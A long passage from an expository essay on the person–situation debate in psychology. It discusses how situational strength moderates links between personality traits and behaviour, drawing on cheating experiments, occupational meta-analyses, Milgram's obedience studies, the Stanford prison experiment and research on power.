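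Across the games, Thielmann and colleagues found average correlations between traits and prosocial behavior ranging from −0.18 to 0.26. A negative correlation means that people with more of the trait behave less prosocially. Even the highest correlation, 0.26, is modest, with the trait accounting for about 7 percent of the variance in behavior. At that correlation, if half the players are above average on the trait and half cooperate, about 63 percent of the high scorers cooperate, compared with about 37 percent of the low scorers.

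People bring stable tendencies to these games, but different games bring out partly different ones. In the research that Thielmann and colleagues cite, people's behavior correlates at about 0.70 to 0.80 between occasions when they play the same game again, and at about 0.40 between different games. Part of that drop is noise. The usual correction for imperfect reliability, dividing 0.40 by 0.75, raises the correlation between games to about 0.53, which is still far from 1. Personality questionnaires capture only part of people's tendencies, so a low correlation with a questionnaire score may mean that the questionnaire did not measure the relevant disposition.

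### Cheating when nobody can check

A social dilemma tests whether people will pay a price to benefit others. To study dishonesty, researchers often use a different kind of task, in which participants roll a die in private and win money if they report a six. The experimenter cannot tell who is lying but can estimate how many are. If *p* is the chance of an honest win and *q* is the share of participants who claim one, the share who would lie after losing is

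*d* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

With a die, *p* is one-sixth. If 40 percent of participants claim a six, *d* is 0.28, so about 28 percent of those who rolled another number lied.

Researchers have studied Honesty-Humility more closely than any other trait in these tasks. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. *Who lies?*, a large reanalysis of cheating experiments, found that the odds of cheating fell by almost half for each additional unit of Honesty-Humility (odds ratio 0.53). Someone with a 40 percent chance of cheating, for example, would have a 26 percent chance with a score one unit higher. Agreeableness was the only other trait related to cheating, and it added nothing to the prediction once Honesty-Humility was taken into account.

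A high chance of winning honestly can make a trait look less important than it is. Suppose that 10 percent of people high in Honesty-Humility and 40 percent of people low in it would lie after losing. If a die roll gives them a one-in-six chance of winning, 25 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second report a win. With a coin toss, the figures are 55 and 70 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15 only because more people win without lying. The reanalysis used a statistical method designed for cheating tasks and found that the effect of Honesty-Humility did not depend on the chance of an honest win.

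### How high stakes can widen differences

A larger prize makes cheating more rewarding, but changing the odds of an honest win does not necessarily do so. A study of dishonesty for money led Li to conclude that strong situations may widen individual differences when they also offer a good opportunity to express the relevant trait.

A large reward for lying shows how this could happen. Suppose that nine of ten people would lie for a minimum of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500 respectively, and the tenth would not lie for any amount. If the prize is $1.50, one person lies and the other nine look equally honest. Five people lie for $30, and eight lie for $300. The variance of their choices rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.16.

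In this example, raising the stakes widens the differences in behavior until about half the group lies, then narrows them. The trait stays the same, but little of it shows when the prize is low. An observer who had seen these people turn down only $1.50 could not tell the woman who would lie for $20 from the man who would never lie. Good behavior at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of how someone will behave when there is much more to gain.

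A defender of Mischel could object that a prize for lying does not make a situation strong in his sense, because he had in mind incentives for the appropriate behavior. Participants in a cheating task are told to tell the truth but can earn more by lying, so the cues conflict and the situation is in one respect weak. The objection is reasonable, and it shows why researchers should check which behavior the consequences favor before counting them as a source of strength. A large fine and a large prize for lying both raise the stakes, but the fine gives dishonest people a reason to act like honest ones, whereas the prize gives them a reason to act differently.

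The evidence that larger rewards have this effect is mixed. Klein, Thielmann and colleagues tested it in *On the robustness of the association between Honesty-Humility and dishonest behavior*, using two experiments with real payments and 322 and 552 participants. In both, people low in Honesty-Humility cheated more, but the strength of the link did not depend on how much the incentives were worth to the participants.

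These experiments count against any general rule that higher stakes make honest and dishonest people differ more. They are less informative about small changes in that difference, because even an experiment with 552 people, divided equally between two conditions, has only about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true correlations of 0.33 and 0.10.

The range of prizes matters too. Among the ten people above, raising the prize from $3 to $4 would change nothing, because nobody's price falls between those sums. A larger prize may also make participants suspect that the experimenter will check their answers, which adds pressure to be honest even as it makes lying more profitable. To find out whether people differ in how they respond to temptation, an experimenter would have to offer sums that some participants would lie for and others would refuse, and convince all of them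 that nobody could catch them.

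## Conscientious workers in tightly and loosely structured jobs

A cheating task lasts a few minutes, but a worker can face the same rules, supervisors and risks for years. A technician in a nuclear plant follows written procedures for most tasks, while a poet decides what to write and when it is finished. If Mischel was right, personality should predict poets' job performance better than technicians'.

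Researchers have tested the effect of situational strength mostly with conscientiousness, the tendency to be organized, dependable and persistent. Its correlation with job performance is 0.13 according to a much-cited average from 1991, but that figure combines all kinds of occupations. In *A meta‐analytic investigation into the moderating effects of situational strength*, Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009) examined whether the correlation differed between strong and weak occupations.

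Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009) rated whole occupations on two of the four facets of situational strength, constraints and consequences, and used these ratings to predict how closely conscientiousness and performance would correlate in each occupation.

| | Strongest occupations | Weakest occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall job performance | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Performance of core tasks | 0.06 | 0.18 |

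Dalal and colleagues give nuclear equipment technicians and subway operators as examples of very strong occupations, and curators, poets and lyricists as examples of very weak ones. They put the highest correlation at 0.24 instead of 0.23. The three-page correction that Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio published as *Erratum* (2012) is also worth consulting for exact figures.

The correlation between conscientiousness and overall performance is about two and a half times as high in the weakest occupations as in the strongest, but it is low in both. Conscientiousness accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in performance in the weakest occupations and less than 1 percent in the strongest. If both scores follow a bell curve, a manager who knows only that a worker is more conscientious than average, and guesses that the worker also performs better than average, will be right about 57 times in 100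 in the weakest occupations and 53 times in the strongest, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

The difference matters more to an employer who hires many people. If the same correlations hold among applicants, hiring only the most conscientious tenth would raise average performance by about 0.40 standard deviations in the occupations with the weakest situations and 0.16 in those with the strongest. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the difference, but even in the occupations with the weakest situations, most of the variation in performance comes from factors other than conscientiousness.

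### Freedom at work and the cost of mistakes

Combining constraints and consequences in one score can hide a conflict between them. A ship's captain can lose the ship through a single error, which makes the situation strong, but also has wide authority on board, which makes it weak. Judge and Zapata (2015) therefore scored the two separately in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*.

The meta-analysis pooled 125 studies of employees, each confined to one occupation, and excluded military and laboratory samples. It covered the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad personality traits: conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience. Conscientiousness had the most data, with 114 studies of 19,607 workers. The other traits had 65 to 74 studies each.

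Judge and Zapata took their scores for the occupations from O*NET, a US government database that rates each occupation's characteristics from 0 to 100. These ratings do not depend on the personalities of the workers in the pooled studies. In Beaty and colleagues' workplace study, by contrast, employees judged their own managers' expectations. To check the database, Judge and Zapata had 81 researchers rate a sample of jobs from their descriptions, and the average ratings agreed fairly well with O*NET's.

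One combined score measured how unstructured the work is, how freely workers can make decisions and how much their tasks vary. Judges and hairdressers have a lot of freedom to make decisions, while ticket agents and tire builders have little. The other combined score measured how much workers' decisions affect results, how serious an error would be and how responsible workers are for other people's health and safety. Errors by surgeons have serious consequences, while errors by ushers rarely do.

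As with captains, workers across occupations tended to have more freedom to make decisions when those decisions had more impact (r = 0.55). Employers seem to give discretion to the people whose choices matter most, so greater consequences can make a job a stronger situation even as looser constraints make it a weaker one.

The table below shows how each job characteristic changed the correlation between a trait and performance, with the other characteristics held constant. A positive number means the trait predicted performance better in jobs with more of that characteristic. "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

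| Trait | Freedom in how the work is done | High stakes | Demands that made the trait more predictive | Demands that made it less predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | None | Independence, creativity, dealing with unpleasant people | Attention to detail |
| Emotional stability | 0.29 | None | Social skills, dealing with unpleasant people | None |
| Extraversion | 0.35 | None | Social skills, competition, dealing with unpleasant people | Attention to detail |
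| Agreeableness | 0.42 | −0.32 | Social skills, dealing with unpleasant people, attention to detail, independence | Competition |
| Openness | 0.20 | −0.23 | Independence, creativity | None |

All five traits predicted performance better when workers had more freedom in how they worked. High stakes made agreeableness and openness less predictive, as the theory predicts, but had almost no effect on the other three traits. The coefficient for conscientiousness was 0.02, which fits poorly with the claim that danger makes even careless explosives handlers careful. Similarly, constraints weaken the link between job satisfaction and performance, but high stakes do not.

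The result is weaker evidence against Mischel's own account, because the O*NET scores for stakes measure how a worker's actions affect clients, coworkers and the company, not how the worker is rewarded or punished for them.

### Demands that bring out particular traits

The last two columns of the table show tests of trait activation theory. The theory predicts, for instance, that calm and sociable people have an advantage as flight attendants and telemarketers, who often deal with angry people. Judge and Zapata made 12 such predictions, and 11 held. Agreeableness predicted good performance better in jobs that need social skills and less well in competitive ones, which shows most clearly why a general theory of situational strength is not enough.

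Judge and Zapata predicted that conscientiousness would matter more in jobs that demand attention to detail, but it mattered less. They then separated the studies that measured orderliness and dutifulness from those that measured striving for achievement. Orderliness and dutifulness predicted performance better in detailed work than in other jobs, while striving predicted it less well. More of the studies had measured striving, which would explain the overall result. This explanation is plausible, since ambitious people may find clerical work frustrating, but Judge and Zapata looked for it only after their prediction had failed.

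They also compared how much of the differences in correlations each theory explained. When they used the two combined scores for strength, trait activation accounted for 59 to 82 percent of the explained differences, depending on the trait. When they entered the six components of strength separately, trait activation still explained more for four traits, but strength explained more for openness.

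The boundary between the theories is blurred, however. Judge and Zapata counted "independence in completing work" as a demand that activates traits, but they defined it partly as guiding oneself with little or no supervision, which is very close to having few constraints. Treating it as a measure of situational strength would shift some of the credit for the findings to that theory. Yet independence was almost unrelated to freedom to make decisions across occupations (a correlation of −0.10), so at least one of the two scores probably measures something other than what its definition suggests.

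The theories are compatible because freedom lets every trait influence behavior more, while the demands of the work determine which traits are useful. Judge and Zapata estimate that the correlation between extraversion and performance rises from an average of 0.12 to 0.29 in the weakest situations, and that the correlation for agreeableness rises from 0.11 to 0.31.

A later synthesis by Wilmot and Ones drew on 15 meta-analyses covering 539 studies and 89,639 workers. Conscientiousness predicted performance in all nine occupational groups, including the military and law enforcement. Other traits predicted performance better where they were more relevant to the work. Soldiers and police officers work under strict rules, so their results agree with the finding that conscientiousness has less influence in strong occupations but still has some.

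### Measuring strength in a particular workplace

An occupation's score is an average, and people in the same occupation may work under very different conditions. Judge and Zapata point out that two cashiers with the same employer can do quite different work if they have different supervisors. Applying the average to every worker ignores these differences. This kind of error usually makes a real effect look smaller, so the strength of the situation may matter more than comparisons between occupations suggest.

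Dalal and colleagues' Situational Strength at Work questionnaire can detect the difference between the two cashiers. The US Army Research Institute published their report, and the Army had a practical interest in the subject because soldiers increasingly had to use their own discretion in ambiguous conditions. If situational strength changes what personality predicts, the same personality test could be useful in selecting people for one military specialty and nearly useless for another.

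With the questionnaire, researchers could examine each facet separately. Clarity changed the relation between conscientiousness and voluntary help, while constraints changed its relation to deliberate harm. This pattern is plausible because a less conscientious employee may help once told that help is expected, but an employee inclined to steal already knows that theft is forbidden, so a locked storeroom does more to prevent theft than another reminder.

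The earlier stand-ins were poor measures of situational strength. The scale's facets correlate only between −0.22 and 0.49 with job characteristics such as autonomy, feedback and conflicting duties, so a study that measured only autonomy missed much of what makes a job strong or weak.

*Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* (2017) examined where workers get their sense of what is expected. Balca Alaybek and colleagues surveyed 363 full-time employees at two points in time, asking about clarity and constraints in the job as a whole and from coworkers, the immediate supervisor and top management. They expected coworkers and supervisors to matter more than top management because the psychologist Kurt Lewin had argued that nearby forces affect behavior more than distant ones.

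That prediction held for only one of the two facets. A second prediction, that top management influences employees through their coworkers and supervisors, held for both. If a head office requires factory workers to wear helmets, but the supervisor ignores bare heads and the older workers laugh at helmets, the rule may do little to strengthen the situation. Surveying people twice helps establish what came first, but the employees reported both the cues and the overall strength of their jobs, so a rule-minded person may have rated everything as stricter.

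In 2016, Lee and Dalal compared 17 manufacturing organizations, which removes many of the differences between occupations as unlike as poet and nuclear technician. Alaybek and colleagues report that conscientiousness was less closely related to safe behavior where the safety climate was strong. Safe behavior also reflects what people do more directly than a general performance rating does.

### Who ends up in which job

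Personality affects which occupations people enter. According to Walton College's *How Personality and Occupation Interact*, a disagreeable person is unlikely to become a nurse, and someone who lacks openness is unlikely to be drawn to a professorship. People may also leave jobs that are stricter or looser than they like. When Dalal and colleagues asked workers directly how well the strength of their job matched their preference, those who reported a poor match were less satisfied, less committed to the organization and more inclined to quit. The pattern was less pronounced when the researchers measured the mismatch indirectly.

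Selection can have the same effect as a strong situation if it narrows the range of a trait among the people in a job. By Rohrer and Arslan's formula, a narrower spread of conscientiousness could by itself lower the correlation from 0.23 to 0.09 only if the spread in the occupations with the strongest situations were about 38 percent of the spread in those with the weakest. Real differences between occupations appear to be much smaller. PsyPost's *New study examines personality profiles across 263 occupations* reports that, among 68,540 Estonian adults, occupation accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of the variance in each of the Big Five, so the typical spread within an occupation was at least 96 percent of the spread in the whole sample.

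Selection of this kind therefore probably explains only part of the difference. It may well explain some, because occupations whose members scored high on the traits linked to good performance also tended to have members with similar scores on those traits. A few very selective occupations could also be far more uniform than average.

Employers select on performance too. A trainee who repeatedly skips safety checks may never qualify as a nuclear technician, and a qualified technician who does so may be dismissed. Those who remain perform more alike, so there is less variation in performance for conscientiousness to predict. Training and the threat of dismissal help make the job a strong situation in Mischel's sense by making careless people more careful, which is a different effect from removing them. A study of current employees alone cannot separate the two effects.

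Occupations with more freedom also differ from others in other ways. In Judge and Zapata's data, freedom in how people work correlated 0.63 with the need for creativity. Their analysis included both, but with eight job characteristics and only 65 studies of openness, it had little information to separate their effects. Differences in pay, education or how long mistakes take to come to light could also matter, and controlling for the eight measured characteristics does not remove them.

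Judge and Zapata acknowledge that job performance is also an indirect measure of behavior. Researchers usually rely on ratings, and a supervisor may credit an orderly employee for results that were mostly luck. This could happen more often in loosely structured jobs, where good work is harder to recognize. Personality correlated more with subjective ratings than with objective measures such as output. But accounting for the type of measure hardly changed Judge and Zapata's results, so it is unlikely that measurement explains the whole pattern.

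An experimenter can avoid the problem of selection by deciding who faces the strong situation. Abben (2019), in *Effects of Personality Retesting on Validity Coefficients as Moderated by Situational Strength*, did this with an in-basket exercise, in which participants handle paperwork like that on a manager's desk. He scored them on coordination, decisiveness, handling of information and awareness of problems, and tested whether the strength of the situation changed how well conscientiousness and its narrower components predicted each score. The results generally did not support his hypotheses.

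This is a reason not to treat the findings from occupations as proof of cause and effect. However, one session with a stack of memos gives habits such as keeping up with routine work little time to show, and laboratory instructions put less pressure on people than a supervisor who can dismiss them.

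## The obedience and prison experiments as tests of what counts as strong

Laboratory instructions can put much more pressure on people than Abben's in-basket exercise did. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, studied how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when an authority figure told them to. His experiments and the Stanford prison study of 1971 became standard examples of strong situations, yet participants within each study behaved very differently from one another. The two studies show how easily psychologists fall into circular reasoning by inferring a situation's strength from uniform behavior, and that a situation can be called strong even when people in it did not behave alike.

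### Milgram's baseline

Each of Milgram's participants believed he was helping with a study of memory and punishment. A rigged draw made him the "teacher" and made another man, Milgram's accomplice, the "learner." The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and seated the teacher at a panel of 30 switches labeled from 15 to 450 volts. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock one step higher than the last. The shocks were fake. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, the first being "please continue" and the last telling him he had no other choice. A teacher who still refused could stop.

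In the first version, which Milgram published in 1963, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and then stopped answering. All 40 men went as far as 300 volts, and 26 of them (65 percent) went on to 450.

Whether these men behaved alike therefore depends on the voltage at which one compares them. Their behavior did not vary at 300 volts, but at 450 volts the variance was 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. Anyone who judged a situation's strength by uniformity would have to call this one overwhelming at 300 volts and weak at 450, although the experimenter and his phrases had not changed.

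The split is less surprising if we rate the situation on the four facets that Meyer, Dalal and Hermida distinguished. Clarity was high, because the experimenter said exactly what he wanted. Consistency was low, because the learner wanted the opposite, and in later versions he shouted to be let out. Constraints were mild, because the door was unlocked and participants could keep their payment whatever they did. The consequences seemed grave for the learner, but the teacher risked only an awkward scene. Participants were under heavy pressure both to go on and to stop, so this was not a strong situation in Mischel's sense.

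Dominic Packer's 2008 meta-analysis of Milgram's experiments supports this reading. Participants who defied the experimenter were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be released. His later screams were no more likely to make people stop, even though he seemed to be in much more pain.

### How obedience moved

Milgram ran about 20 versions of his experiment with roughly a thousand people, changing one or two features at a time. The results below come from his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*. The last column is the variance in whether people went to 450 volts.

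| Version | Share who went to 450 volts | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 2.5% | 0.02 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 0% | 0 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 10% | 0.09 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | About 20% | 0.16 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 40% | 0.24 |
| Learner sits in the next room | 65% | 0.23 |
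| Someone else presses the switch | 92.5% | 0.07 |

The situation clearly affected the average, mostly in ways an outsider could have guessed. But ordering teachers to continue also raised the variance more than ninefold compared with leaving them free to choose.

The version with two experimenters fits the theory least well. One experimenter told the participant to continue and the other told him to stop. Inconsistent instructions weaken a situation by definition, so participants should have differed more, but 18 of the 20 stopped at the switch where the disagreement began. Presumably they did not want to hurt the learner, and the conflicting orders left nothing to overcome that reluctance. The same reluctance explains why nearly everyone chose mild shocks when free to choose.

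As with people who stay peaceful because nobody has provoked them, uniform behavior here does not show that the situation was strong.

### Who obeyed

Milgram was sure that personality had something to do with obedience but admitted that he had not found out what. He and Alan Elms did report in 1966 that fully obedient participants scored higher than defiant ones on the F-scale, a questionnaire about conventional values and submission to authority. Some later studies linked obedience to traits ranging from trustfulness to hostility, but some of these were badly designed, and many other studies found no link.

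In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) studied the Big Five traits and obedience in a French television studio. Participants thought they were taking part in the pilot of a game show. They questioned a contestant whom they could hear but not see, and gave him a supposed shock for each mistake. The shocks rose in steps of 20 volts to 460. The host, a weather presenter on national television, urged participants on when they hesitated. In the standard version, 81 percent of 32 participants obeyed to the end. When the host left the stage early in the game, only two of seven did.

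About eight months later, the researchers telephoned participants for what looked like an unrelated opinion poll and gave them a short personality questionnaire. Among the 66 who answered, the highest shock a person had given correlated 0.34 with conscientiousness and 0.26 with agreeableness. The correlations with the other three traits were close to zero. People further to the political left tended to stop sooner.

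These correlations are modest and, with 66 people, imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.54 for conscientiousness and from 0.03 to 0.47 for agreeableness. But they are not small compared with the effects of the situation. Bègue and colleagues cite a calculation that Milgram's own changes to the procedure had effects equivalent to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40. The correlation for conscientiousness is also higher than the 0.23 that Meyer and colleagues found for job performance in the occupations with the weakest situations, although a single act in a studio is a very different outcome from years of work.

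Because the questionnaire came after the experiment, people who had obeyed might have described themselves as dutiful to justify what they had done. This is less likely because the delay was long, the questionnaire's purpose was disguised, and traits like dutifulness change slowly.

The result appears to count against Mischel, because it shows that traits can predict behavior in a setting that psychologists have long treated as the model of a strong situation. But the researchers left out the participants whose host had walked off, so they could not test whether personality matters more once the pressure eases. A defender could also reply that the studio cannot have been such a strong situation if personality predicted behavior there. Psychologists accepted the label "strong" for decades, however, and withdrawing it because of the result would be circular and make the theory impossible to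 refute. The defender can fairly make that reply only on grounds that were available beforehand, such as the contestant's pleas, which made the cues inconsistent from the start.

The most disturbing finding is that conscientious people and agreeable people in the studio were more willing to keep shocking a man who was begging them to stop. Employers would pick conscientious people to handle explosives, and agreeable people are usually kind. The host was polite and had rules to keep, so the situation gave people a chance to be dutiful and accommodating as well as a chance to be merciful.

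### A prison with few rules for the guards

In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues built a mock prison in a basement corridor at Stanford University. Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* that they chose the 24 men who seemed most stable, mature and law-abiding from 75 who answered a newspaper advertisement, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. They had planned to run the prison for up to two weeks but stopped after six days. By then they had released five of the ten prisoners, most of them in acute distress, and judged that at least a third of the 11 guards had become far more aggressive than anyone would expect in a simulation.

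The prisoners were in a strong situation. They lived in barred cells, had to memorize a list of rules and could be put in an unlit closet for breaking them. The guards' situation looks weak. According to the original account, they received "only minimal guidelines": an instruction to keep reasonable order and a ban on physical violence. The prisoners could do little to stop them, and the guards risked almost nothing. Their uniforms, nightsticks and mirrored sunglasses suggested a way to behave, as did the prison films they had seen, but they still had a great deal of discretion.

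Even so, Haney and colleagues presented the study as evidence of the situation's force. They concluded that the prison was pathological in itself and could distort the behavior of normal people.

Mischel's theory predicts that people in the guards' position will differ in how they behave, and the guards did. Some were tough but kept to the rules, some invented humiliations well beyond what the role required, and a few were passive and seldom forced prisoners to do anything. Guards on the evening shift gave more than twice as many commands as those on the other two shifts. Harassment was often worse when a guard was alone with a prisoner and out of range of the recording equipment. One guard tried to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement all night, longer than the guards' own rules allowed, and to hide this from the researchers, whom he thought too soft.

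Personality tests taken the day before did not predict which guards would turn cruel, but this is weak evidence that personality played no part. With 11 guards, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the highest average correlation that Thielmann and colleagues found in economic games. Haney and colleagues had also chosen people who were alike, which would have lowered any correlation. They acknowledged this and wrote that they could not rule out an important effect of personality.

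One trait, measured by the F-scale, did predict how long prisoners stayed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If taken at face value, this would mean that personality mattered greatly in the strong role and not at all in the weak one, the reverse of what Mischel predicted. But the correlation is too unreliable to support a theory in either direction. The sample was ten people, and the researchers themselves decided when to release someone. The reported averages are also inconsistent. Prisoners who stayed averaged 7.78 and those released early averaged 3.20, which for two groups of five gives an overall average of 5.49, but the report gives 4.78.

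Random assignment supports the conclusion that the roles made guards and prisoners behave differently on average, but it does not show that the role caused the differences among the guards.

### Coaching, and Zimbardo's reply

Later evidence suggests that the guards had more guidance than the original report implied. Le Texier's article *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) draws on the study's archives and interviews with 15 participants. It reports that the guards received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners and did not know that they were also subjects of the experiment. The original report partly supports this, since it mentions that the guards generally thought the researchers were interested mainly in the prisoners.

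In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* highlights an 18-minute recording of a meeting between a reluctant guard and David Jaffe, the undergraduate who played the warden. Jaffe told him that every guard had to be a "tough guard" and that the success of the experiment depended largely on how the guards behaved.

A guard who heard from one of the researchers that he was helping them, and believed it, was in much the same position as Milgram's teachers. This coaching made the situation stronger and pushed guards toward harshness.

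Zimbardo answered his critics in the 2018 *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*. He maintains that the guards received no formal or detailed instructions, and that the team asked them to be firm but never brutal. He says he told them at the orientation that they could create boredom, frustration, fear and a sense of powerlessness but could not hit anyone. He also says that no guard was domineering during the first two shifts, and that several became much tougher only after the prisoners rebelled on the second day. His main argument is that some guards stayed decent throughout, so the cruel ones must have acted on their own initiative.

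The timing is a fair point, because Jaffe's talk cannot by itself explain a change that followed a rebellion. The argument from differences among the guards is weaker. Milgram's participants also responded differently to orders, so the fact that some guards stayed decent does not show that nobody pressed the others to be harsh. The argument also undermines Zimbardo's own case, because if some guards were cruel on their own initiative while others under the same conditions were not, part of the explanation lies in the guards, and the study is a poor demonstration that the situation overrides the person.

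Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue instead, in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, that a role is unlikely to produce cruelty unless leaders persuade people that it serves a worthy cause. Jaffe's appeal to the success of the experiment fits this account well. Haslam and Reicher had earlier run their own mock prison for BBC television, where the guards were hesitant and the prisoners came to dominate them. Zimbardo rejects this study as a replication because everyone knew the cameras were on and the researchers often intervened. These objections are reasonable, but he also suggests that the result could be further evidence of the power of the situation, in this case reality television. If both cruel and timid guards are evidence of the situation's power, no behavior could count against the claim.

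A better approach is to change the prison regime and see whether behavior changes too. Lovibond and colleagues did this in Australia in 1979 by running mock prisons under several regimes. According to Zimbardo, they concluded that hostility came mainly from the regime rather than the personal characteristics of prisoners and officers. That conclusion is about averages, so officers under the same regime could still have differed greatly.

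### Who answers an advertisement for a prison study

Random assignment made the Stanford guards comparable to the prisoners, but not to people who would never have applied. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, tested whether this matters. They placed two newspaper advertisements at universities in Kentucky and Tennessee. One invited male students to join "a psychological study of prison life," in nearly the same words as the original Stanford advertisement, and the other left out "of prison life."

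After screening, the researchers compared 30 volunteers for the prison study with 61 for the other study. The prison volunteers scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and lower on empathy and altruism. According to the manuscript version, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, the largest gap, in aggressiveness, was 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and the prison volunteers were not extreme as a group. A statistical model that used all seven traits correctly classified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

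Carnahan and McFarland did not simulate a prison, so they could not see whether their volunteers would have abused anyone. They also could not know who had volunteered in 1971, but the original data contain a hint. The Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on the F-scale, compared with 3.78 for the 2,099 people its developers tested in the 1940s and 4.73 for a group of inmates at San Quentin prison. A comparison across a quarter of a century is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the participants were average young men.

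Haney and Zimbardo objected in 2009 that such explanations keep relying on personality despite the accumulated evidence about situations. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, answered that the prison study takes too little account of who enters a situation and who gets picked for it. They are surely right about this, since people outside the laboratory often ask for positions of control over others. The commander of the guards at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003, testified that two of the men most involved had volunteered for that part of the prison because they had worked in corrections.

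The self-selection study changes what the prison study can show, but it does not show that bad character alone caused the abuse. Small differences between volunteers could have grown as guards copied one another, and the same men might have behaved well under a warden who asked for restraint.

### Personality strength

People could behave differently under the same situational pressure if some are easier to influence than others. Dalal, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Strength and Situational Influences on Behavior*, use the term "personality strength" for how firmly a person's dispositions govern behavior, whatever those dispositions are. This is different from having a high score on a trait. Two accountants may be equally honest on average, but one is honest in any company while the other is scrupulous or careless depending on how their colleagues behave.

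People with the same trait score could behave differently under the same orders if they differ in how much weight they give those orders. Suppose that behavior is a weighted average of what the situation demands and what the person is inclined to do, on a scale from 0 (stop at once) to 10 (go to the end). The experimenter demands 10. Two men are both inclined toward 2, so they would behave the same without orders and get the same score on any test of that inclination. The first gives the demand a weight of 0.2 and ends at 3.6, while the second gives it a weight of 0.8 and ends at 8.4. A researcher who measured only the trait would find that it predicted little and might conclude that personality had no effect, even though the gap comes entirely from a personal difference in how much weight each man gives the demand.

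Personality strength could explain why Milgram's participants divided so sharply while ordinary trait scores predicted so little, but nobody has shown that it does. Dalal and colleagues note that research on it is rare in organizations and scattered across several disciplines under different names, including self-monitoring and cross-situational consistency. The idea can also be misused in the same way as situational strength, because anyone can say after the experiment that those who refused had strong personalities. To test it, a researcher would have to first measure how steady people are, for example by recording how much their behavior changes across ordinary situations, and then see who refuses.

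Steadiness is not a virtue in itself, because someone with a firm habit of doing their duty may be harder to talk out of obeying than someone with no firm habits.

### Pressure has a direction

A good test avoids circularity by rating a situation's strength before anyone has acted in it, but Milgram's experiments show that this is hard to do. He described the procedure to 39 psychiatrists, who predicted that only about one participant in a thousand would go to 450 volts. If he had asked them what a participant ought to do, they would presumably have agreed that he ought to stop. A rating based on agreement about proper conduct would have classed this as a strong situation that pushed people to refuse.

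Raters therefore need to judge each source of pressure separately. In Milgram's laboratory they would record what the experimenter wants, how persistently he can ask and what he can do to someone who refuses, and then answer the same questions about the learner. Going through the procedure up to the moment of choice would help them first, because a written description conveys little of how it feels to contradict the experimenter. The theory predicts uniform behavior when all the pressures point the same way, but it should predict a split when strong pressures oppose each other, and a single score for overall strength would hide that opposition.

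Whether a strong situation does any good also depends on the direction in which it pushes people. Red lights and safety rules keep bad impulses in check, but pressure suppresses good dispositions just as readily. When teachers in Milgram's laboratory could choose the shock level, one man in 40 went to 450 volts. Under orders, 26 in 40 did. Most of these men had no inclination to torture a stranger, and they would have done less harm in a weaker situation. If the teachers had been sadists and the experimenter had told them to stop, the orders would have prevented harm.

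## Experiments that give people power

People have power over others when they control outcomes those others care about and depend little on them in return. For example, a landlord with a long waiting list has power over his tenants, and a professor has power over a student who needs a reference. Power should make a situation weaker, mainly by loosening constraints and reducing consequences, because fewer people can stop or punish the powerful. If Mischel was right, dispositions should then influence behavior more.

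The Stanford prison study had too few guards to test this prediction. Other experiments have included more people but given them much less power. Researchers put participants in charge of a partner, let them divide money among followers, or just ask them to write about a time when they were in charge.

### Three hypotheses about power

Suppose a company promotes two clerks, one generous and one greedy, to jobs where each divides a bonus between herself and her staff. Power might reveal the clerks' dispositions, so that the generous one shares the bonus and the greedy one keeps it. It might change their dispositions, making both greedier. Or it might make both respond to whatever cue is at hand, so that they share the bonus after seeing a charity's leaflet and keep it after reading an email about executive pay.

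| If power… | Differences between people | Average behavior | Effect of a passing cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| reveals dispositions | Grow | Depends on who has power | Shrinks |
| changes dispositions | Need not grow | Shifts in one direction | Need not change |
| makes people follow cues | Grow without a cue, shrink with one | Depends on the cue | Grows |

These hypotheses can all be partly true, and they are easy to confuse. A clerk who acts greedily after a promotion may have been changed by power, or may have wanted the money all along and never had a chance to take it. To show that power changed someone, researchers have to keep the temptation the same and vary only the power, or measure the person's disposition again afterward.

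### Values and reputation in a negotiation

*Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) argues that power frees people from outside influence, so that their own inclinations guide them. Its fourth experiment tested whether a trait or a fact about the situation better predicted how 72 students approached a negotiation.

The trait was social value orientation, which is how much weight people usually give to someone else's outcome when they divide something. Participants made nine choices that measured it. In a choice of this kind, a participant might have three options: $5 for each person, $6 for herself and $3 for the other, or $5 for herself and nothing for the other. A prosocial person takes $5 each, which gives the pair the most in total. An individualistic person takes the $6. A competitive person leaves the other with nothing, because that puts her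 furthest ahead. Galinsky and colleagues classified participants who made the same type of choice at least six times. They grouped individualistic and competitive people as "proself," which gave them 35 proself and 25 prosocial participants. The other 12 were too inconsistent to classify.

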